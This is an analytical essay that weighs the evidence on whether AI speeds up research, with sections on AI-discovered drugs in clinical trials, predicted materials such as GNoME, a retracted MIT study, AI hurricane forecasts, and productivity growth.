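A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to patients and waiting. Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that AI does best when it has plenty of relevant observations, a precise goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and reliable. Drug development, materials science and weather forecasting all depend on the physical world, but they meet these conditions to very different degrees.

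### Drugs in human trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients.

Regulators don't record whether AI helped to discover a drug, so every count depends on how its compilers define an AI drug. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, cites an analysis of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by 1 March 2026. Only five had reached Phase 3. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) gives a similar count of 117 drugs, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight Phase 2.

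The number of approvals also depends on the definition of an AI-discovered drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, lists none with full approval from the FDA, the American regulator. But Heffernan reports that in September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a drug for bile duct cancer from a company that combines machine learning with laboratory experiments. China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, the drug's developers used a chemical screening method to narrow a library of 49 billion compounds to about a hundred. AI then picked nine to test, and six performed well.

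The next decision, on the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, is due in early 2027. In its Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. The drug's discoverers used machine learning together with physics simulations, and their head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is a clearer case of AI drug discovery because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. Its Phase 3 results are due in October 2029.

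### Success rates against the usual ones

The table compares success rates for AI drugs with several estimates for the whole industry. The last column, the product of the first two, is the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through Phase 2.

| Group | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drugs, Boston Consulting Group (2024) | 80–90% | about 40% | 32–36% |
| AI drugs, the analysis of 129 (2026) | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
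| All drugs, biotech industry association | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| All drugs, FDA | about 70% | about 33% | 23% |

AI drugs are about twice as likely as others to get through both Phase 1 and Phase 2, according to the 2024 figures. The 2026 figures show them doing no better than the industry average, because a higher failure rate in Phase 2 cancels their advantage from Phase 1. The size of the Phase 1 advantage also depends on which industry average is used, and it is small if 70% of ordinary drugs pass that phase.

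In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between AI programmes at small biotech companies and other programmes at similar companies. The AI programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage, and did about as well as the others in Phase 2. If AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2. But the group was small, and industry-wide success rates didn't change.

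Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules but doesn't yet reduce uncertainty about the biology. Even the gain in Phase 1 may have another cause. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

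The evidence from Phase 2 trials is too thin to show whether AI companies' drugs succeed more often than average. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares their 40% success rate with an industry average of 29%, but notes that they had completed only ten trials. If four out of ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 140 completed Phase 2 trials to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 29%.

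### Faster discovery, slower trials

AI has shortened the first stage of drug development at some companies. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, says it needs 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for preclinical testing, compared with its figure of 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. The midpoints of these ranges differ by about two years. If a drug normally takes 12.5 years to reach the market, saving two years makes the whole process only 1.2 times as fast. The remaining stages limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

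Clinical trials haven't sped up to match. Roland reports that development times across the industry grew in 2025 and equalled the longest of the past decade, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients. AI might help with enrolment, but in one randomised test, staff who used a language model to check whether patients qualified for a trial were somewhat more accurate but barely faster, taking 37.4 minutes per chart against 37.8 without it.

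The small number of approvals is weak evidence that AI has failed. The first AI-designed drug entered human trials in January 2020, and its developers dropped it two years later. Cancer drugs, which make up more than half of the 129, take an average of 10.8 years to complete all three phases of trials. At that pace, even a successful cancer drug that began trials in early 2020 wouldn't finish them until late 2030.

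The current candidates would also add little to the total number of new drugs. If 15% of the 129 candidates get through Phase 2, about 20 will reach Phase 3. That is about two a year over a decade, compared with the 79 new drugs that reached patients worldwide in 2025. A large rise in the innovation rate would require many more candidates or a much higher success rate.

The history of drug development is a reason to care more about the success rate. According to Shaywitz, earlier advances such as genomics and automated screening did not obviously improve the drug industry's overall productivity. A 2026 review that Shaywitz co-wrote calls the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". In the review's model of drug development, raising success rates around Phase 2 would help most. Databases already list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only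 a few thousand drugs are on the market.

Better evidence about which proteins to target helped end Eroom's law, but AI has so far helped more with designing molecules than with choosing targets. The AI researcher Daphne Koller, whose company uses machine learning to study disease, reports that about a quarter of the drug–target pairs under development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. Designing more molecules for the same targets would produce more drug candidates but do little for diseases whose biology remains poorly understood.

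### Materials on paper and in the laboratory

The numbers are much larger in materials science than in medicine, but most are counts of predictions. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, describes an AI system called GNoME that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. The researchers judged about 380,000 of these to be the most stable and so the best candidates for laboratories to make.

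Google DeepMind described the 2.2 million predicted crystals as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Earlier computer searches had found about 28,000 stable crystals in a decade, or 2,800 a year, and at that rate 2.2 million would take 786 years. Counting only the 380,000 most stable ones reduces this to 136 years. Both calculations compare predictions with earlier predictions, not with materials that anyone has made.

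Laboratories had already independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME predicted. This supports GNoME's accuracy, but it also means that chemists found those materials without its help. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists who reviewed the predictions in 2024, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Making the materials could be automated too. Also in 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In many cases it had probably produced a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The A-Lab showed that a machine can run such experiments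 quickly, but people still had to work out what it had made.

Neither project reported a material in commercial use, which isn't surprising after three years. Scientists described the lithium cobalt oxide electrode in 1980, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. At that pace, a crystal predicted in 2023 would reach customers in 2034.

### A result that nobody could check

The most striking evidence that AI speeds up research on materials turned out to be unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper.

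In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site.

If the experiment had been real, it would have filled a large gap in the evidence. Most studies of AI in research compare scientists who chose to use it with those who didn't, and few follow the scientists' ideas as far as a product. The results were believable because they showed a large gain in discoveries and a smaller one in finished products, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but fitting the theory didn't make the data reliable.

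A forecaster who used the 44% figure should drop it entirely rather than give it less weight. That leaves no estimate from this source, but it isn't evidence that AI has no effect. The company was anonymous, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis. Insilico's figures on its own speed and OpenAI's figures on its agents are more credible because the companies are known, but outsiders can't fully check those either.

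### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting, like medicine, depends on the physical world, but its feedback comes faster. Forecasters have decades of records for training a model, a storm's position is easy to define, and everyone can see within days whether a prediction was right.

AI has greatly improved forecasts of tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which it equates to roughly a decade of progress. That matches the historical pace for weather forecasts in general, a gain of one day per decade. Dubach notes in *Weather Forecasts Have Improved a Lot* that a four-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was 30 years ago.

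The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Briefly's *Google's new hurricane model was breathtakingly good this season* reports that the model's five-day forecasts of storm positions in the 2025 Atlantic season were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main American weather model. Google's error was 54% smaller. But human forecasters combine several models and do better than the American model alone. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, found that through early September 2026 Google's model beat the official American forecasts by up to 30% at five days.

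Over the 13 storms of the 2025 season, the model was the most accurate at nearly all ranges, including five days. Its first real-time test, on Hurricane Erin, had made it look weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that it did best on that storm at 72 hours or less, while evacuation decisions depend on forecasts of three to five days.

This is the best case so far of AI beating a historical rate of improvement in a physical field, though it may be a single jump. The rate itself has risen if accuracy now improves by another day every few years, but if it returns to a day per decade, forecasters have made a one-time gain of ten years. People designed the model and decided what it should predict, so this is not a case of automated research. It shows how useful AI can be as an invention but provides little evidence of how many inventions AI can make.

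### Output per hour in 2026

If AI were already making the whole economy more inventive, productivity should eventually grow faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the previous two years and slightly above the average of about 1.9% a year since 1988.

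One would expect an ordinary figure even if research had sped up greatly, because discoveries take time to affect output. Someone has to turn a discovery into a product, test it, build the equipment to make it and persuade customers to buy it. This process hasn't begun for the proofs of 2026, and most AI-designed drugs are still in trials.

Suppose research normally adds 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and each year's inventions come into use in equal parts over the next ten years. If AI doubled the number of inventions in every field at once, growth would rise by only 0.04 points in the first year and take ten years to rise by the full 0.4. The first-year rise would be too small to detect, because productivity growth varies by far more than that from one quarter to the next.

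A high figure would be equally hard to interpret, because output per hour can rise without faster research. It rises when companies buy more equipment or use AI to answer customers' emails, and when a recession closes the least productive firms.

### How much growth comes from research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that people overestimate the contribution of research to growth, and so expect too much from automating it. It starts with official estimates for the United States since 1988:

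- Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, of which TFP growth made up 0.8 points.
- Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 points.
- Publicly funded research contributed roughly another 0.2, according to a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens.

Research accounts for half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Around half of the growth in output per hour comes from more equipment and buildings, and the rest comes from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing methods.

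Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A 1% rise in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI estimates is five times the effect of a 1% rise in research. It concludes that AI companies will earn most of their money from ordinary tasks rather than research, especially since much of the benefit of research goes to competitors and customers. Epoch AI expects automating all research to add at least a few percentage points to growth, but it expects automating everything else to add more.

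Epoch AI accepts that the official estimates may miss many of the benefits that spread from one company's research to others. But even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% rise in research would raise output by about 0.3%, still only half the effect of a 1% rise in labour.

Another reply is that new equipment is partly a result of research. Companies buy more machines when better technology makes them worth buying, and without better technology they would eventually stop increasing the number of machines per worker. In the standard model of growth, each point of TFP growth leads to about 1.7 points of growth in output per hour once investment has caught up. The 0.4 points from research then become 0.67, which raises research's share of the total from 20% to 35%, still a minority.

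Epoch AI's figures also compare equal percentage increases, and a 1% rise in ordinary labour takes 20 times as many AI workers as a 1% rise in research. Suppose a country has 20 ordinary workers for every researcher and adds nine AI workers per researcher. Using Epoch AI's figure of about 0.12 for research and 0.6 for labour, output eventually grows by these factors:

- all nine do research: 10^0.12 = 1.32
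- all nine do ordinary work: (29/20)^0.6 = 1.25

With the higher figure of 0.3 for research, the first result rises to 2.0. The example somewhat exaggerates the value of research, because researchers also need laboratories and equipment, and the benefits take years to arrive. But it suggests that while capable AI is scarce, society may gain more by using it for research. Once AI is plentiful enough to do most work, the total gain from ordinary tasks becomes larger than the gain from research, as Epoch AI argues. Companies may choose ordinary work before then, since they can charge for it.

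Epoch AI also expects AI to take over much ordinary work before it can do all of a researcher's job. Epoch judged that just six of 14 tasks performed by medical scientists require only abstract reasoning. The others include preparing tissue samples and using laboratory equipment. The slow progress of AI drugs fits this prediction, but the rapid automation of software research at AI companies fits it less well, because little of that work is physical.
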